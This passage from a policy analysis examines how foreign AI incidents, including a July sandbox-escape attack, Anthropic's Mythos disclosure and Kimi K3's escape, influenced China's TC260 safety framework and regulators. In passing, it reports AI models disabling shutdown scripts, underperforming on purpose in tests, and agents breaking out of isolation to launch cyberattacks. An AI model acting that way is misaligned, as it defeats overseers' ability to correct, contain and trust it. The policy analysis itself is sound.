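Only the last case has all four elements, and nobody outside the companies involved could have described it before mid-July, so it meets the first two tests. The third is partly met because TC260 credits industry reports, which confirms that the example came from published cases but doesn't identify them. On the fourth test, the framework was certainly in preparation before July, but this example cannot have been part of it then. TC260 almost certainly based the sentence on the July attack, and may have taken the words about configuration from Anthropic's disclosure.

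The clearest effect of the attack on the framework is one sentence in the 48-page Chinese text. Without the attack, TC260 would still have had its examples of models that disabled a shutdown script or underperformed on purpose, both known from laboratory tests in 2025. It would also have kept the appendix on agents and the principle of preventing loss of control, which dates from the second edition. The warning about agents that launch cyberattacks on their own might have been shorter, though the tests of Mythos could have supported much of it.

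A sentence in guidance can become more important later. Singer and Sheehan describe how CAC created a register in its 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms and later adapted it for generative AI. But when TC260 advised watching for self-replication in 2024, the standard that followed did not require this. The sentence about broken isolation may or may not become more important.

### What else could explain the changes?

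The framework's yearly schedule explains why a new edition appeared in September, but not what it contains. The schedule may also make foreign incidents look more influential than they are. An attack in July can appear in an official document eight weeks later, while the same attack in October might not appear in one for almost a year.

The spread of agents within China is the best explanation for the May opinions and for the framework's long appendix on agents. In its preface, TC260 says that work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents are moving quickly from a few professional settings to the general public. A regulator seeing this would want rules on permissions and logs even if no American sandbox had failed.

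Leadership priorities matter too, since Xi asked for early warning and emergency response in April 2025. On 31 March 2026, a week before the Mythos announcement, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the central government's tone on AI in the new five-year plan "remarkably subdued". Weak technology does not obviously explain that tone, since Chinese developers then had seven of the 28 strongest language models on one index. But the restraint may have come less from concern about loss of control than from doubts about the economic benefits, which Fu had described among Chinese elites.

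Foreign research and rules also influenced China without an accident to prompt it. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, prominent Chinese experts took part in the British summit at Bletchley Park and signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helped make the subject a legitimate policy concern, though secondary to growth. Almost two years before the Hugging Face attack, Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing.

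By July 2025 this interest had produced fairly specific proposals, so regulators looking for ways to deal with an escaping model already had Chinese work to draw on. Zhang and colleagues describe a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The thresholds cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological threats. In July 2025, Chinese companies also updated their safety commitments to include stronger assessment of misuse in frontier fields, and five more companies signed.

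Foreign research is only partly a rival explanation, because the publication of a laboratory test in which a model resists shutdown also counts as a foreign incident in the broad sense. On that definition, foreign incidents influenced China more, and more slowly, than the events of 2026 alone suggest, because other examples in the same part of the framework are based on results from 2025.

Rivalry in cyber capability best explains the official response to Mythos. TC260 warns in its preface that AI has made cyberattacks more automated, larger in scale and more intelligent, and that this could reshape the traditional contest between attackers and defenders. The state security minister and CAC's Wang Jingtao made similar arguments in September, and Wang mainly proposed better Chinese defences. But Anthropic's disclosure intensified this rivalry, so it is not independent of the foreign incidents.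 Mythos clearly affected what Chinese officials said about cyber defence, but there is much less evidence that it made them more afraid of AI getting out of control.

### Why wording changes more easily than direction

The cycle of looser and tighter control that Singer and Sheehan describe depends on both the economy and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. Since early 2025 these have pulled in opposite directions. DeepSeek's success restored confidence, but venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half year on year in the first quarter of 2025.

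An agent that breaks out of an American laboratory does not change either factor much. Even a return to tighter control would not necessarily make laboratories safer. The early signs of control that Singer and Sheehan found in 2025 included mandatory labels on AI-generated content, official screening of DeepSeek's potential investors, and DeepSeek employees reportedly having to hand in their passports. These measures control information and people but do not test what a model does.

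ChatGPT was different because it damaged the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. A foreign accident would probably change the direction of policy only if it similarly affected how leaders see China's own position.

Changing the wording of guidance is much easier. The economic planner has promoted evaluations in which officials must assess how new regulations would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. Adding a sentence to guidance that describes a model's bad behaviour costs companies nothing, so they have little reason to oppose it. A rule requiring every developer to isolate its hacking tests and pay outsiders to inspect them would cost money, and companies could argue that it would slow them down while American rivals moved ahead.

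The split between expertise and authority also makes quick action harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to regulate them, and those with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. In China, technical experts can describe a sandbox escape in a TC260 document within weeks, but they can't order Moonshot to change its tests. The officials who could give that order would first need a way to check whether the company had obeyed.

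An incident can still add urgency. An official who already wants stricter rules for agents can use the Hugging Face attack to argue that the danger is real, much as CAC's Wang Lihong cited sandbox escapes in September. But officials can also draw a reassuring lesson. According to Channel NewsAsia's summary of the Reuters report on China's preparations, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology". An official with that view may conclude from the July attack that OpenAI managed its agents badly and that better monitoring would have been enough.

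### Does the danger have to come home first?

Kyle Chan thinks China will take meaningful action on AI safety only once it is a domestic priority. His view draws on Chinese climate policy a decade ago, according to ChinaTalk, and the history broadly fits. Foreign governments had long pressed China to limit its emissions, but heavy smog in Beijing in January 2013 made coal an urgent problem at home. The State Council adopted a plan against air pollution that September, and in November 2014 Xi pledged that China's carbon emissions would peak around 2030.

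The comparison also suggests how ordinary problems with AI could lead to protection against more serious ones. Burning less coal reduces both smog and carbon emissions. Similarly, limiting what an office agent can access, keeping reliable logs and having a way to shut it down quickly prevent data leaks, and would also help contain a more dangerous agent. But rules for office agents would not, for example, make a laboratory isolate a model it is testing for hacking skills.

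Much of the evidence from 2026 supports Chan. State bodies restricted OpenClaw once it was popular in China, although its flaws had been known for weeks. Fears about jobs, which affect Chinese workers directly, appeared in policy documents. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, Z.ai could still publish the weights of a model it had described as unexpectedly good at hacking. In early September, ChinaTalk itself judged that Beijing expected cyber threats to reach China eventually but was not "feeling urgent quite yet".

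There is also evidence against Chan. TC260's first framework, in 2024, included the risk of an AI seizing control, although no such accident had happened anywhere. The ethics review measures of April 2026 imposed binding duties on laboratories, although China had not had an AI disaster. Whether these count against Chan depends on what "meaningful action" means. If it includes guidance and ethics committees, China acted before any disaster at home. If it means binding tests of whether frontier models can escape, China has not acted yet and Chan could still be right.

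His argument is also hard to disprove, because any strict new rule could be taken as proof that safety had become a domestic priority. A fair test would need evidence of that priority from before the rule, such as money for testing, more technical staff at CAC, or a specific commitment in a national plan.

A foreign accident may be enough to prompt change when officials see that their own country uses similar technology. Fukushima seems to have had this effect in China, although no Chinese reactor had failed. In March 2011 China had 13 reactors in operation and more than two dozen under construction, mostly on the coast, so its leaders could easily imagine the same accident at home.

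Kimi K3's escape in August offered that kind of recognition, since a Chinese model had behaved much like the American ones. By early December, no regulator was publicly known to have required anything of Moonshot in response. Chan's argument would predict this, but so would a simpler explanation, that Chinese regulators did not yet have the staff or legal powers to inspect how a developer tests its models.
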